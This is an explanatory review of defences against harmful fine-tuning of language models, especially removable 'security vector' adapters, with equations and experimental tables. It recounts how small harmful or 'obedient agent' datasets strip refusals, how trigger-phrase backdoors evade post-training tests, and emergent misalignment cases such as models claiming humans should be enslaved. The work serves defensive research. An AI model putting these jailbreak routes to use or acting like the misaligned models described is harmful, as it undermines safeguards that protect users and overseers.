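# Making harmful behaviours hard to learn in large language models: security vectors and related defences

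## How fine-tuning teaches harmful behaviour, and who controls it

Fine-tuning means training an already trained model further on a smaller dataset. Companies use it to turn a general large language model, the kind of system behind chatbots, into a legal assistant or a coding tool, and individuals can afford to do it at home. Fine-tuning can also make a safe model harmful. In 2023 two research groups showed that training on a hundred bad examples, and in some cases ten, makes a model answer most of the dangerous requests it used to refuse.

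Defences against learning harmful behaviour during fine-tuning fall into two families. One adds a removable part to the model during fine-tuning. *Making Harmful Behaviors Unlearnable for Large Language Models* (Zhou, Lu and colleagues, 2024) describes an early example, the security vector. This is a small set of extra weights that already produces the harmful behaviour, so the model's own weights have little left to learn. The trainer removes the extra weights before the model is used. The other family changes the model's own weights. Developers either confine harmful knowledge to parameters that they then delete, or train the model before release so that later harmful fine-tuning works poorly. Which defences can help depends mostly on who runs the training.

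### What a training step does

Supervised fine-tuning needs pairs of a prompt $X$ and a target response $Y$. Take a request that a model ought to refuse: "Write an email that looks as if it came from my neighbour's bank and asks for her password." The model assigns a probability to every token (a word or a piece of one) that could open the reply, then to every token that could come second, and so on. The loss adds up how improbable the model found the target:

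$$L(\theta) = -\sum_{j} \log P(y_j \mid X, y_{<j}; \theta)$$

Here $\theta$ stands for the model's parameters and $y_{<j}$ for the part of the target before token $j$. The training program computes the gradient, the direction in which the loss rises fastest, and moves the parameters a small step the other way, $\Delta\theta = -\eta \nabla_\theta L$, where $\eta$ is the learning rate.

How far the parameters move depends on how wrong the model's prediction was. If the target begins with "Sure", a safety-aligned model, meaning one trained to refuse harmful requests, might give that word a probability of 0.001. The loss on the word is then about 6.9, and the gradient on the word's score is 0.999 in size, close to its maximum of 1. A model that already complies might give the word a probability of 0.99, making the loss and the size of the gradient both about 0.01. Zhou and colleagues conclude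 from this that harmful data can produce a large loss in a safety-aligned model, which makes the behaviour easy to learn, and that a model whose output already matches the target learns very little from it. The removable safeguards all rely on the second conclusion.

Refusal training uses the same process with a different target. *Llama 2* (2023), Meta's paper on its open-weight chat models, reports that annotators wrote 27,540 pairs of prompts and answers. One prompt asks for a brutal "roast" with swearing, and the written answer declines and offers constructive feedback. Meta computed the loss only on the answer tokens. It then had annotators choose between pairs of model outputs, trained one scoring model for helpfulness and another for safety on those choices, and used the scores to train the chat model further. This training makes a refusal far more probable than the bank email, but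 it doesn't necessarily remove the model's ability to write the email. A few gradient steps in the opposite direction can reverse the change in probability.

### LoRA adapters

Full fine-tuning changes every parameter. Hu, Shen and colleagues (2021), in *LoRA*, proposed a cheaper route that most of the work on removable safeguards builds on. They freeze a weight matrix $W$ of the original model, with $d$ rows and $k$ columns, and train two thin matrices beside it: $B$, which is $d \times r$, and $A$, which is $r \times k$. The layer then computes

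$$h = Wx + BAx$$

The rank $r$ is small. $B$ starts at zero, so the adapter has no effect when training begins. A constant divided by $r$ scales the adapter's contribution.

For one square matrix of width 4096, full fine-tuning trains 4096 × 4096 = 16,777,216 numbers. With rank 8, the setting in *Bayesian Low-rank Adaptation for Large Language Models* (2023), a LoRA adapter has 8 × (4096 + 4096) = 65,536, or about 0.4% of that. This reduction made LoRA popular, but for safety work it matters more that the adapter is separate from the model's own parameters, its backbone. Training the adapter leaves the backbone unchanged, and anyone who holds the adapter can switch it on, subtract it again or swap in another. A trainer can just as easily freeze the adapter and train the backbone, as in fine-tuning with a security vector.

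### The 2023 findings

In *Fine-tuning Aligned Language Models Compromises Safety*, Qi, Zeng and colleagues (2023) fine-tuned GPT-3.5 Turbo through OpenAI's paid service and Llama-2-7b-Chat directly, since they had its weights. Before and after fine-tuning, they tested each model on 330 harmful instructions from 11 categories that Meta's and OpenAI's usage policies prohibit. GPT-4 rated every response from 1 to 5. The harmful score is the mean rating, and the harmful rate is the share of responses rated 5.

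| Fine-tuning data | GPT-3.5 Turbo, harmful rate | Llama-2-7b-Chat, harmful rate |
|---|---|---|
| 10 harmful examples, 5 passes | 1.8% → 88.8% | 0.3% → 50.0% |
| 100 harmful examples, 5 passes | 1.8% → 91.8% | 0.3% → 80.0% |
| 10 "obedient agent" examples, 10 passes | 0% → 87.3% | 0% → 68.2% |
| Alpaca (benign instructions), 1 pass | 5.5% → 31.8% | 0.3% → 16.1% |
| Dolly (benign instructions), 1 pass | 4.5% → 23.9% | 0.6% → 12.1% |

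The ten-example run on GPT-3.5 Turbo cost less than $0.20, and on Llama it took five gradient steps. The "obedient agent" examples contain nothing toxic, but they train the model to take on an identity that puts obedience first. None of the moderation tools Qi and colleagues tried flagged them. The testers also invoked the obedient identity when they gave the model harmful instructions, so the obedient-agent row measures what an attacker can get out of the model, which may be more than an ordinary user would encounter.

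Safety also declined in the benign rows, even though Alpaca and Dolly are ordinary instruction-following datasets and nobody involved meant harm. The decline was much smaller than with harmful data but appeared in every case, and it generally grew with higher learning rates and smaller batches. Qi and colleagues suggest that the model partly forgets its safety training, or that helpfulness and harmlessness conflict, but they did not determine which explanation is correct.

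In *Shadow Alignment*, Yang, Wang and colleagues (2023) found much the same across eight open-weight models from five organisations. Fine-tuning used 100 examples and took about an hour on a single graphics processor. On 200 held-out questions from three categories absent from the training data, the share of violating answers rose from 0–25.5%, depending on the model, to 98–99.5%. The models kept their abilities. Llama-2-13B-Chat, for example, averaged 55.8 on six standard benchmarks before fine-tuning and 55.1 after. The training data were all in English, but the effect carried over to Chinese and French.

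These models are now old, but the finding about benign data has held up, at least in part, on newer ones. *Security in the Fine-Tuning Lifecycle of Large Language Models* (Li, Liu and colleagues, 2026) tests attacks and defences under one protocol and reports that purely benign samples can still compromise instruction-tuned models. It also reports that attack success varies greatly between models, so the percentages from 2023 are a poor guide to any particular system today.

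### Emergent misalignment

In all of these experiments, the model became more willing to do what a user asked. Betley, Warncke and colleagues (2026), in *Training large language models on narrow tasks can lead to broad misalignment*, describe a stranger effect, which they first reported in 2025. After they fine-tuned a model to write insecure code, it began to misbehave on questions unrelated to programming, claiming, for instance, that humans should be enslaved. This is called emergent misalignment. It differs from a loss of refusal because such a model can still refuse direct harmful requests, as *Activation Steering Induces Emergent Misalignment* (2026) points out. It might decline to write the bank email but give dangerous advice to someone who only said they were bored.

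Studies from 2026 disagree about how common the effect is. In *Overtrained, Not Misaligned*, Schreiber and Goldstein (2026) reproduced it in GPT-4o, then fine-tuned twelve open-weight models on insecure code and, for comparison, on secure code. Two of the twelve, both with more than 200 billion parameters, became consistently more misaligned when trained on the insecure code. Three others did so with one random seed but not the other. In *Not All Misalignment Is Alike*, Domingues, Akhtar and colleagues (2026) call the effect robust across model families and sizes. *Emergent Misalignment Recruits a Pre-existing Persona Subspace* (2026) compares the two-in-twelve result with a study in which all four versions of a model, each pretrained on different data, showed the effect.

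Much of the disagreement probably comes from the training data. Schreiber and Goldstein themselves cite earlier results in which Qwen3-32B showed no emergent misalignment after training on insecure code, but about 42% after training on bad medical advice. Some of the rest comes from measurement. The original study found a rate of 20% on its eight headline questions, which were picked because the answers were interesting, and 6% on its 48 pre-registered questions. Domingues and colleagues add that the rate also depends on the choice of judge and cut-off score, and that a loss of ability can be mistaken for misalignment. So the effect is real, but a figure for its frequency means little without the dataset, the model and the questions.

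Researchers also disagree about whether ordinary training precautions prevent emergent misalignment. Schreiber and Goldstein saved copies of their models during training and found that, on average, a model had learned 93% of the coding task before misalignment became detectable, which suggests stopping training early. However, in *What Shapes Emergent Misalignment?*, Zhang, Weckauff and colleagues (2026) found that misalignment grew steadily as the training loss fell in most of their runs, and that varying the learning-rate schedule never produced a clearly better-aligned model at the same loss. Both results can be true, because Schreiber and Goldstein counted a copy as safe when it showed no statistically significant decline in alignment, and a small early drift would pass that test.

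### Who runs the training loop

One case is the honest trainer with contaminated data, such as a software firm that fine-tunes a model on support tickets bought from a broker, some of which contain abuse or insecure code. The firm runs the training, holds the weights and wants a safe result, so it can use any defence, including cleaning the data, attaching a removable safeguard, stopping early, or testing the finished model and repairing it. However, it has to guess what kind of harm the data contain before it can guard against that harm.

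In hosted fine-tuning, a customer supplies the data and a provider runs the training. When Qi and colleagues used OpenAI's service in 2023, they could upload examples and set the number of passes through them, but they never saw the weights. The provider can therefore build a safeguard into the training loop that the customer cannot remove. But the customer still chooses the data, and a hostile one can tailor it to whatever the provider does. Qi and colleagues tested some of the provider's options on GPT-3.5 Turbo. Mixing 100 refusal examples with 100 harmful ones cut the rate of harmful responses from 91.8% to 23.0%, still far above the 1.8% before fine-tuning. Testing the model after training worked less well against a determined customer. A model trained to misbehave only when a hidden trigger phrase appeared gave harmful responses to 4.2% of the plain test questions and 63.3% of those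 with the trigger.

Anyone can download an open-weight model's parameters and fine-tune them with their own training code. Security vectors and other removable safeguards offer no protection here, because they work only if whoever trains the model switches them on. The developer also cannot inspect the training data or audit the resulting model. Any protection must therefore be in the weights when the model is released.

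An attacker can publish a poisoned adapter for others to download, a route that Li and colleagues list alongside tampered data, direct access to weights and hosted services. The victim does no training, so a defence that acts during fine-tuning has no chance to work, and the user has to check the adapter itself.

### Four aims that are easy to confuse

Suppose a dataset of customer-service dialogues contains a hundred exchanges in which an assistant writes emails like the one to the neighbour. Filtering aims to remove those exchanges before training. If it catches all of them, the model probably continues to refuse the bank email, although benign data can also cause some drift. Filters often miss harmful examples, however. On the 100 explicitly harmful examples of Qi and colleagues, OpenAI's public moderation tool flagged 17% of the instructions and 21% of the answers, whereas GPT-4 as judge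 caught every one. Even a better filter would miss harm that no reader can see. *Language models transmit behavioural traits through hidden signals in data* reports that training on number sequences from a misaligned model can cause misalignment, even after numbers with sinister associations, such as 666, are removed.

To make a behaviour unlearnable, the trainer keeps the hundred exchanges in the training data but prevents the backbone from learning the compliance in them, while still letting it learn the customer-service work. If someone then asks for the bank email, the model should refuse, as it did before, even though it still knows what such an email looks like.

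Machine unlearning starts with a model that already has the knowledge or behaviour and trains it out. If the firm discovers the hundred exchanges only after its model has begun to write the emails, unlearning is the tool it has left. The firm can aim just to make the model refuse again or, more ambitiously, to make it unable to write a convincing email. A persistent concern is relearning, in which a little further training brings back what unlearning appeared to remove.

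Before any further fine-tuning, an immunised model behaves like an ordinary safety-aligned model and refuses to write the bank email. If a stranger downloads it and fine-tunes it on a hundred such emails, however, the training should go slowly, fail, or leave a model too damaged to write anything useful. A bank that fine-tunes the same model on its real correspondence should ideally notice no difference from an ordinary model.

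## Building a security vector and fine-tuning with it

Zhou and colleagues first described security vectors in a paper posted in November 2023. The revised version, published in 2024 in the Findings of the Association for Computational Linguistics, adds a term to the training objective and shortens the adapter's training run.

Suppose the software firm with the broker's support tickets wants to use one. Its work has five steps:

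1. The firm trains a LoRA adapter on about a hundred harmful prompts and answers, leaving the backbone fixed.
2. Towards the end of that training, it alternates between moving the backbone a little towards the harmful answers and refitting the adapter.
3. While training the adapter, it also penalises any change in the model's output on unrelated prompts.
4. It then fixes the adapter, leaves it switched on, and fine-tunes the backbone on the support tickets.
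5. It removes the adapter and puts the backbone into service alone.

Below, $\theta$ stands for the backbone's parameters and $\theta_s$ for the adapter's. For a prompt $X$, $f(X;\theta;\theta_s)$ is the output of the backbone with the adapter, and $f(X;\theta)$ is the output of the backbone alone.

### Training the adapter

The first step is ordinary supervised fine-tuning, except that only the adapter moves:

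$$\min_{\theta_s} \; \mathbb{E}_{(X,Y)\sim D_{harm}} \; L\big(f(X;\theta;\theta_s),\, Y\big)$$

$L$ is the usual loss and $D_{harm}$ is the harmful dataset. Zhou and colleagues drew their 100 pairs from Anthropic's Red Team dataset, which contains conversations in which people tried to get harmful answers out of language models. They chose single-turn exchanges that the dataset's own scores marked as clearly harmful, and excluded them from the fine-tuning and test data. They built a second vector, aimed at made-up facts, the same way, using 100 questions with deliberately wrong answers written by GPT-4.

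They published these settings for the Llama-2-7B models:

| Part of the method | Setting |
|---|---|
| Adapter | LoRA, rank 64, alpha 16 |
| Adapter training | AdamW optimiser, learning rate 0.001 with linear decay, 10 epochs, batches of 32 |
| Alternating (min-min) stage | begins after 80% of the steps; three adapter steps for each backbone step |
| Penalty on unrelated prompts | weight 0.01, on 200 random samples from LIMA |
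| Backbone fine-tuning | Adafactor optimiser, learning rate 0.001 with linear decay, usually 5 or 10 epochs, batches of 32 |

LoRA multiplies the adapter's contribution by its scaling constant, alpha, divided by the rank, which here is 16/64, or a quarter. At rank 64, the adapter for a square matrix of width 4096 has about 3% as many parameters as the matrix. A hundred examples in batches of 32 make four steps per epoch (one pass through the data), and training takes only about forty steps in all. In the 2023 version, Zhou and colleagues trained for 30 epochs to ensure convergence.

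The model should now write the email that asks the neighbour for her bank password when the adapter is on, and refuse exactly as before when it is off, because the backbone has not changed. The firm has to keep the adapter secure, because anyone who has both it and the backbone has a harmful model.

### The min-min stage

At this point the adapter fits the harmful data only in combination with the original backbone. Once fine-tuning begins, the backbone's weights shift with every batch of support tickets, and the combination may no longer predict the harmful answers so well. The loss on those answers would then rise, and the gradient with it. The second step prepares the adapter for this. Zhou and colleagues write the objective as

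$$\arg\min_{\theta} \; \mathbb{E}_{(X,Y)\sim D_{harm}} \Big[ \min_{\theta_s} L\big(f(X;\theta;\theta_s),\, Y\big) \Big]$$

The inner minimisation adjusts the adapter to make the harmful answers as probable as possible, given the current backbone. The outer minimisation adjusts the backbone towards the same answers. In practice, the trainer alternates between one step on the backbone and three on the adapter. The adapter has to fit a series of slightly different backbones because it is meant to keep the harmful behaviour unlearnable at every stage of the backbone's later training.

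The size of the trial steps seems to matter. In the 2023 version, protection weakened when fine-tuning used a learning rate five times higher than the one used to make the vector, and recovered when Zhou and colleagues made a new vector at the higher rate.

The formula's outer minimisation trains the backbone on harmful data, even though the firm wants to keep the backbone clean. Zhou and colleagues explain that this stage "aims to simulate parameter updates", and they describe the adapter as a way to produce harmful behaviour without altering the backbone. This suggests that the trainer makes the trial steps on a copy, or restores the original weights afterwards. The paper doesn't specify either, so anyone reproducing the method should check how the accompanying code handles the backbone. If the trial steps stayed in place, fine-tuning would start from weights that had already moved towards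 compliance, though probably not far, since the adapter already fits the data well by then. Saving the original weights still seems worthwhile, since it only takes storage.

### Unlearnable examples

The min-min objective comes from research on privacy. Huang, Ma and colleagues (2021), in *Unlearnable Examples*, wanted to stop companies from training image models on people's photographs without their consent. The person they set out to protect controls her own photographs but has no say in the training. Before she uploads a picture $x$ with label $y$, she adds noise $\delta$ that is too faint to see:

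$$\min_{\theta} \; \mathbb{E}_{(x,y)} \Big[ \min_{\|\delta\|_p \le \epsilon} L\big(f'_{\theta}(x+\delta),\, y\big) \Big]$$

Here $f'_\theta$ is a stand-in model that she trains, and $\epsilon$ limits the strength of the noise. Huang and colleagues looked for noise that improves a model's predictions during training, whereas earlier research had mostly studied noise that makes them worse. If the loss on a picture is already close to zero, the model has "nothing" to learn from it.

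They tested the idea on CIFAR-10, a benchmark of small photographs in ten classes. The procedure trains the stand-in model for ten steps, improves the noise on every picture in up to twenty small updates, and repeats both until the model misclassifies fewer than 1% of the noisy pictures. It outputs only the noise, so it doesn't matter what the outer minimisation did to the stand-in model's weights. Zhou and colleagues applied the same objective in a setting where the model itself is the output, so what happens to the trial steps matters there.

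A standard image classifier labelled about 95% of new pictures correctly after training on the clean pictures, but only about 20% after training on the noisy ones. Guessing would get 10% right. To protect a single class, Huang and colleagues added noise only to the bird pictures. The model then failed to recognise birds but learned the other nine classes more or less normally. A security vector also has to be selective, blocking the learning of harmful behaviour while letting the model learn other things.

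The protection had two weaknesses, incomplete coverage and adversarial training. When Huang and colleagues added noise to 80% of the pictures and left 20% clean, the model reached about 87% accuracy, compared with 84% for a model trained on the clean pictures alone. The noisy pictures contributed little, as intended, but the model learned what the classes look like from the clean ones. Adversarial training, in which the trainer perturbs each picture to make it harder while the model learns, raised accuracy on the protected data to about 85%. *Robust Unlearnable Examples* (2022) explains that the noise lowers the loss on the protected picture, but a small further perturbation can raise the loss again and give the model something to learn. The paper proposes a min-min-max objective, which chooses noise that keeps the loss low even after such a perturbation.

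Faint noise can't be hidden in text, because sentences are made of separate words and vary in length. Zhou and colleagues therefore leave the data unchanged and put the loss-reducing part inside the model. This requires control of the training loop, which Huang and colleagues assume their photographer doesn't have. Adversarial training is less of a worry for security vectors, because an honest trainer has no reason to sabotage its own safeguard, but incomplete coverage remains a problem.

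### The penalty on unrelated prompts

An adapter trained only on harmful pairs might change the model's answers to everything. It might, for instance, make every reply begin with "Sure". The 2024 version adds a penalty against this:

$$\min_{\theta_s} \; \mathbb{E}_{X\sim D} \; KL\big(f(X;\theta),\; f(X;\theta;\theta_s)\big)$$

$D$ holds prompts unrelated to the target behaviour. KL is the Kullback–Leibler divergence, which measures how far one probability distribution departs from another. For distributions $p$ and $q$ over the next token, it is $\sum_i p_i \log (p_i/q_i)$, which is zero only when $p$ and $q$ are identical. Suppose the original model gives one token a probability of 0.9 and another 0.1, and the adapter changes both to 0.5. The divergence is then 0.9 × log(0.9/0.5) + 0.1 × log(0.1/0.5), or about 0.37.

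Zhou and colleagues minimise this penalty together with the harmful loss, after multiplying it by 0.01 (0.005 in one run with a large share of harmful data). In the example, the penalty then comes to less than 0.004. A harmful token with a probability of 0.01 has a loss of 4.6, so the penalty hardly restrains the adapter early in training. It matters more once the adapter has made the harmful answers probable and their loss is small.

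The 200 prompts came from LIMA, a dataset of ordinary instructions and answers that Zhou and colleagues also used in some of their later fine-tuning runs. In those runs, the penalty therefore had an advantage that the firm might not have unless it can identify some clean support tickets.

### Fine-tuning and removal

The firm now fixes the finished adapter, written $\theta_s^*$, and trains the backbone on its own data, $D_{sft}$:

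$$\theta^* = \arg\min_{\theta} \; \mathbb{E}_{(X,Y)\sim D_{sft}} \; L\big(f(X;\theta;\theta_s^*),\, Y\big)$$

This is the normal fine-tuning objective, except that the adapter is active for every prediction and the training program updates only the backbone. The program doesn't need labels showing which tickets are harmful, because the adapter should make the loss small on them and leave it unchanged on the others.

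After the last batch, the firm switches the adapter off and uses $f(X;\theta^*)$ without further training. The firm can also reuse the adapter in later runs, as Zhou and colleagues did for most of the experiments in the 2023 version of their paper.

The method preserves whatever safety the model had at the start but adds none. Zhou and colleagues acknowledge that a security vector is not meant to change existing behaviour. For the base Llama-2-7B, which Meta had not trained to refuse, they first trained the model on 100 benign examples to give it a safe starting point.

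### A one-logit example

A model with a single adjustable number makes it possible to calculate how much protection an adapter provides. Let the model either comply with a harmful request or refuse it, and let the probability of complying depend on one score, the logit $z$:

$$p = \sigma(z) = \frac{1}{1+e^{-z}}$$

If an aligned model's probability of complying is $p = 0.01$, its logit $z$ is about −4.6. When the training data contain a compliant answer, the loss is $-\log p$ and its gradient with respect to $z$ has size $1-p$, here 0.99. Switching on an adapter that adds 8.5 to the logit raises it to 3.9 and the probability to 0.98, which shrinks the gradient to about 0.02.

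To see how this plays out over a whole training run, treat training as continuous, with a learning rate of 1. If the adapter adds $a$, the backbone's own logit rises at the rate

$$\frac{dz}{dt} = 1-\sigma(z+a) = \frac{1}{1+e^{z+a}}$$

Integrating from a starting value $z_0$ to a later value $z_1$ gives the time that the change takes:

$$t = (z_1 - z_0) + e^{a}\,\big(e^{z_1} - e^{z_0}\big)$$

The backbone alone complies half the time when its own logit reaches zero, so the table uses $z_0 = -4.6$ and $z_1 = 0$. One unit of time counts as one step.

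| Adapter adds | Compliance at the start, adapter on | Gradient at the start | Steps until the backbone alone complies half the time |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 (no adapter) | 1% | 0.99 | 5.6 |
| 3 | 17% | 0.83 | 24 |
| 5 | 60% | 0.40 | 150 |
| 8.5 | 98% | 0.02 | 4,870 |

The strongest adapter makes the initial gradient fifty times smaller but makes learning almost 900 times slower. Learning slows by the larger factor because the gradient keeps shrinking as the backbone learns. The backbone has to make most of its progress when there is almost no loss left to reduce. By the time its own logit reaches zero, the combined logit is 8.5 and the combined probability is 99.98%.

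Training the adapter takes fewer steps. Under the same assumptions, its contribution rises from 0 to 8.5 in about 58 steps, because it only has to lift the combined probability from 1% to 98%.

This example relies on simplifying assumptions. In a real model, requests don't share a single logit, and a training step changes millions of weights, each of which affects many outputs. The example also uses plain gradient descent, whereas Zhou and colleagues trained the backbone with Adafactor, an optimiser that divides each gradient by a running estimate of its usual size. If an optimiser did this perfectly in the one-logit model, every step would be the same length however small the gradient was, and the backbone would reach 50% compliance in 4.6 steps with or without the adapter.

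Zhou and colleagues nevertheless measured strong protection, even on purely harmful data, so small gradients can't be the full explanation. There are two other possible explanations, which the experiments don't test. Perhaps the gradients that remain with the adapter on vary between examples and partly cancel, while those of an unprotected model all push towards compliance. When the data also contain benign examples, these probably supply most of the gradient and so set the scale by which Adafactor divides.

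The most important assumption is that removing the adapter subtracts exactly what it added. This is true for one layer with a given input, because the adapter's output is a separate term in a sum. But a language model has dozens of layers, with nonlinear functions between them. Switching off the adapter in an early layer changes the input to every later layer, and the weights in those layers have changed during fine-tuning.

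Suppose training has raised the combined logit slightly, from 3.9 to 4.0. If the adapter still contributes 8.5, the backbone alone has a logit of −4.5 and complies about 1% of the time. If changes in the backbone have reduced the adapter's contribution to 5, the backbone alone has a logit of −1 and complies 27% of the time. The training loss would be the same in both cases, because the program computes it with the adapter on. The firm has to test the model with the adapter off to find out which has happened.

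### Learning is slower, not impossible

A security vector slows the backbone's learning of a harmful behaviour but doesn't stop it. In the example, the gradient is never zero, even with 8.5 added, and the backbone's compliance reaches 10% after about 500 steps. A run with more epochs or a higher learning rate is more likely to reach that level. "Unlearnable" therefore means that the backbone learns too slowly for the behaviour to appear within a given training run, so a vector that works for a short run may not be enough for a much longer one.

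Protection also depends heavily on how strongly the adapter responds to each example. When the adapter's contribution is large, each unit it adds to the logit multiplies the delay by about 2.7. If the adapter adds only 3 units instead of 8.5 on an unfamiliar kind of request, the firm gets 24 steps of delay instead of 4,870.

A few harmful examples that the adapter covers poorly can undo much of the protection on the others. In a hypothetical set of 100 harmful examples that all push on the same logit, suppose the adapter adds 8.5 on 90 of them and only 3 on the other ten. The backbone then reaches 50% compliance after about 230 steps. If the adapter adds nothing on those ten, it takes about 54 steps. The 90 well-covered examples contribute almost nothing to this, much like the noisy pictures in Huang and colleagues' experiment. The backbone learns from the other ten, and what it learns applies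 to all 100. This fits Qi and colleagues' earlier finding that ten harmful examples were enough to undo most of a model's safety training.

The firm should build the vector from varied examples. If its hundred harmful pairs are all fraudulent emails, the adapter may respond weakly to insecure code or harmful medical advice. Zhou and colleagues list as a limitation that a vector may work less well on data that differ greatly from its training set. In hosted fine-tuning, a hostile customer can look for such gaps.

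### Why the backbone can still learn benign tasks

For benign data, by contrast, the firm wants the adapter to add nothing. In one example from Zhou and colleagues, the model is asked who a person called Sam is and told to answer in a fixed format. The target is a bracketed list of his name, sex and age, but the model writes an ordinary sentence. Training on harmful requests has not taught the adapter to write bracketed lists, and the penalty discourages any change to the answer. So the loss stays as large as it would be without the adapter, and the backbone learns the format at its normal speed. In the one-logit model, this corresponds to the row with no adapter, where learning takes 5.6 steps.

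The model should also keep the new skill once the adapter is removed. If the adapter contributed nothing to the answer about Sam during training, removing it does not change that answer.

An adapter that affects benign answers can interfere with fine-tuning in two ways. If it already pushes the model towards the target, it slows down the learning that the firm wants, just as it slows down harmful learning. If it pushes the model away from the target, the backbone learns to compensate. For example, if the adapter made every reply slightly abusive, the backbone would learn to be more polite than the support tickets require, and would stay too polite after the firm removed the adapter. The penalty guards against both problems, and in an ablation study, the version without it learned its new task less well.

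However, 200 general prompts cover few requests that closely resemble the harmful ones. For example, a bank may want to train its model on real messages that ask customers to confirm a payment. These resemble the email to the neighbour in wording and format, so an adapter trained on fraudulent emails may respond to them too. The backbone would then be slow to learn these harmless messages. The bank could reduce the problem by including some of them among the prompts for the penalty, which would teach the adapter to respond to fraud rather than to banking.

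## What the experiments on security vectors show

Zhou and colleagues ran most of their tests on Llama-2-7B, both the base version and the chat version that Meta had trained to refuse harmful requests. They fine-tuned each model on the same data twice, once in the ordinary way and once with a security vector switched on. They then removed the vector and compared the results.

Two of the harmful training sets contained 100 and 1,000 exchanges from the Anthropic Red Team dataset. A third contained the ten "obedient agent" examples that Qi and colleagues used. In some runs, Zhou and colleagues mixed the harmful exchanges with a new task to check whether the model could still learn something useful. The chat model's task was to memorise profiles of 100 invented people and recite them in a fixed format. The base model had to learn to follow instructions, using the LIMA dataset.

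The experiments tested the models on three sets of harmful prompts: 100 from the Red Team dataset, one set on hateful speech and one on controversial topics. GPT-3.5 rated every answer from 1 to 5, using judging instructions from Qi and colleagues. It also scored the models out of 10 on MT-Bench, a test of multi-turn conversation. The original chat model got 6.94.

### Main results

The harmful rates below are averages over the three sets of prompts.

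| Model and training data | Harmful rate, unprotected | Harmful rate, with vector | MT-Bench, unprotected | MT-Bench, with vector |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Chat, 10 "obedient agent" examples | 60% | 0% | 4.97 | 6.34 |
| Chat, 100 harmful | 47% | 0% | 6.38 | 6.67 |
| Chat, 1,000 harmful | 55% | 0% | 6.21 | 6.76 |
| Chat, profiles only | 4% | 0% | 3.80 | 6.01 |
| Chat, profiles + 100 harmful | 28% | 0% | 5.17 | 6.59 |
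| Chat, profiles + 1,000 harmful | 54% | 0% | 5.66 | 6.69 |
| Base, LIMA only | 18% | 12% | 5.51 | 5.77 |
| Base, LIMA + 100 harmful | 54% | 24% | 5.40 | 5.69 |
| Base, LIMA + 1,000 harmful | 61% | 25% | 4.99 | 5.53 |

With the vector, the chat model gave no answer that the judge rated 5, even after training on ten times as many harmful examples as were used to make the vector. It also learned the new task and recited every profile exactly, but the test repeated the training questions, so it measured only memorisation.

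The clearest example of what the vector blocks is the "obedient agent" run, in which the model, trained with the vector active, learned the identity in the data but not the compliance. It started calling itself by the obedient agent's name but still refused to explain how to shoplift.

In the profiles-only run, the vector also changed what the backbone learned from harmless examples, a side effect that was welcome in this case but that the theory doesn't predict. Ordinary training on 100 harmless profiles lowered the MT-Bench score from 6.94 to 3.80, but with the vector on it fell only to 6.01. If the vector had no effect on benign data, the two scores should have been about the same.

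The results for the base model are weaker. On the Red Team prompts, training on LIMA plus 100 harmful exchanges gave a harmful rate of 74% without the vector and 22% with it. Zhou and colleagues describe the protected model as comparable to one trained on LIMA alone without a vector, which had a rate of 20%. That is fair for these prompts, but on controversial topics the protected model had a rate of 22%, compared with 10% after LIMA alone. Averaged over all three sets, adding 100 harmful exchanges doubled the harmful rate from 12% to 24% with the vector on throughout.

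The chat model probably did better because it began with extensive refusal training, whereas the base model had only a brief safe start from 100 benign examples. Training on LIMA also teaches a model to follow instructions, and the penalty on unrelated prompts keeps the vector from interfering with that learning. As a result, the model will follow some harmful instructions too.

### Other behaviours and other models

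Zhou and colleagues also tested the vector for made-up facts. They fine-tuned the models on 100 questions with deliberately wrong answers, then measured accuracy on TruthfulQA, a set of questions that many people get wrong because of common misconceptions. On its stricter multiple-choice measure, the chat model's accuracy fell from 29.1% to 21.4% after ordinary training but was 29.4% after training with the vector. When the wrong answers were mixed with the profiles, accuracy was 20.1% without the vector and 27.2% with it. The method therefore isn't specific to refusals, although there was less damage to prevent here, since ordinary training lowered accuracy by about eight points but raised the harmful rate from 0% to 73%.

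A vector made for one behaviour gave little protection against the other. When Zhou and colleagues fine-tuned on harmful data with the made-up-facts vector switched on, the harmful score was only slightly lower than without any vector. The reverse combination helped truthfulness only slightly. Zhou and colleagues speculate that any security vector makes the backbone a little slower to learn to follow instructions, which might also explain the odd result with the profiles. The software firm therefore can't expect a vector built from abusive support tickets to stop the model from learning false product information. It would need a second vector, but they tested only one at a time.

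The 100-example harmful run was repeated on two other chat models, each with about seven billion parameters. Ordinary fine-tuning raised the harmful rate of Mistral-7B-Instruct from 6% to 82% and that of Qwen-7B-Chat from 1% to 86%. With security vectors, the rates were 5% and 2%. These runs used only harmful data, so they don't show whether either model could have learned a new task at the same time.

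### Ablation studies

Zhou and colleagues trained the base model on LIMA plus 100 harmful exchanges using vectors that lacked either the penalty on unrelated prompts or the min-min stage. The harmful scores come from the Red Team prompts.

| Vector | Harmful score | MT-Bench | MMLU (general knowledge) |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 4.20 | 5.40 | 42.95% |
| Complete | 1.97 | 5.69 | 45.77% |
| No penalty on unrelated prompts | 1.04 | 4.20 | 42.29% |
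| No min-min stage | 2.66 | 5.20 | 45.28% |

Without the penalty, the harmful score fell almost to the minimum of 1, but the model became a much worse assistant. The vector presumably lowered the loss on LIMA's answers as well as on the harmful ones, so the backbone learned less from both. The penalty therefore lets the backbone learn the task, but also some harmful compliance. A weight between zero and the usual 0.01 might give a better balance.

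Leaving out the min-min stage raised the harmful score from 1.97 to 2.66, a moderate loss of protection given that the score without any vector is 4.20. It also slightly lowered the MT-Bench score. Most of the protection in this run came from training an adapter on harmful examples and leaving it on.

The size of the adapter mattered only when there was a lot of harmful data. With 100 harmful examples, a security vector of rank 1 protected the chat model as well as one of rank 64. With 1,000 examples, the harmful rate was 25% at rank 1, 10% at rank 8 and 0% at ranks 32 and 64. Zhou and colleagues suggest that a larger adapter captures the behaviour more deeply and so generalises better. Longer training may also have contributed. In batches of 32, ten passes through 100 examples take 40 steps, while five passes through 1,000 take 160. If a security vector only slows learning, weaker vectors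 should fail first when training is longer.

The data used to build the vector mattered at least as much. AdvBench is a collection of harmful requests whose answers nearly all begin with the same formula, "Sure, here is", followed by a description of the request. Zhou and colleagues built one vector from 100 AdvBench examples and another from 100 of the more varied Red Team exchanges. They then fine-tuned the chat model on each kind of data and tested it on the Red Team prompts:

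| Fine-tuning data | No vector | Red Team vector | AdvBench vector |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100 Red Team examples | 73% | 0% | 29% |
| 100 AdvBench examples | 95% | 1% | 0% |

The vector trained on varied data worked on both datasets. The one trained on uniform data worked on that kind of data but left a harmful rate of 29% on the other dataset. An adapter can fit AdvBench largely by making one opening phrase probable, which does little to lower the loss on answers that open differently. But 29% is still far below the 73% without protection, so the vector trained on uniform data had learned something more general than the phrase.

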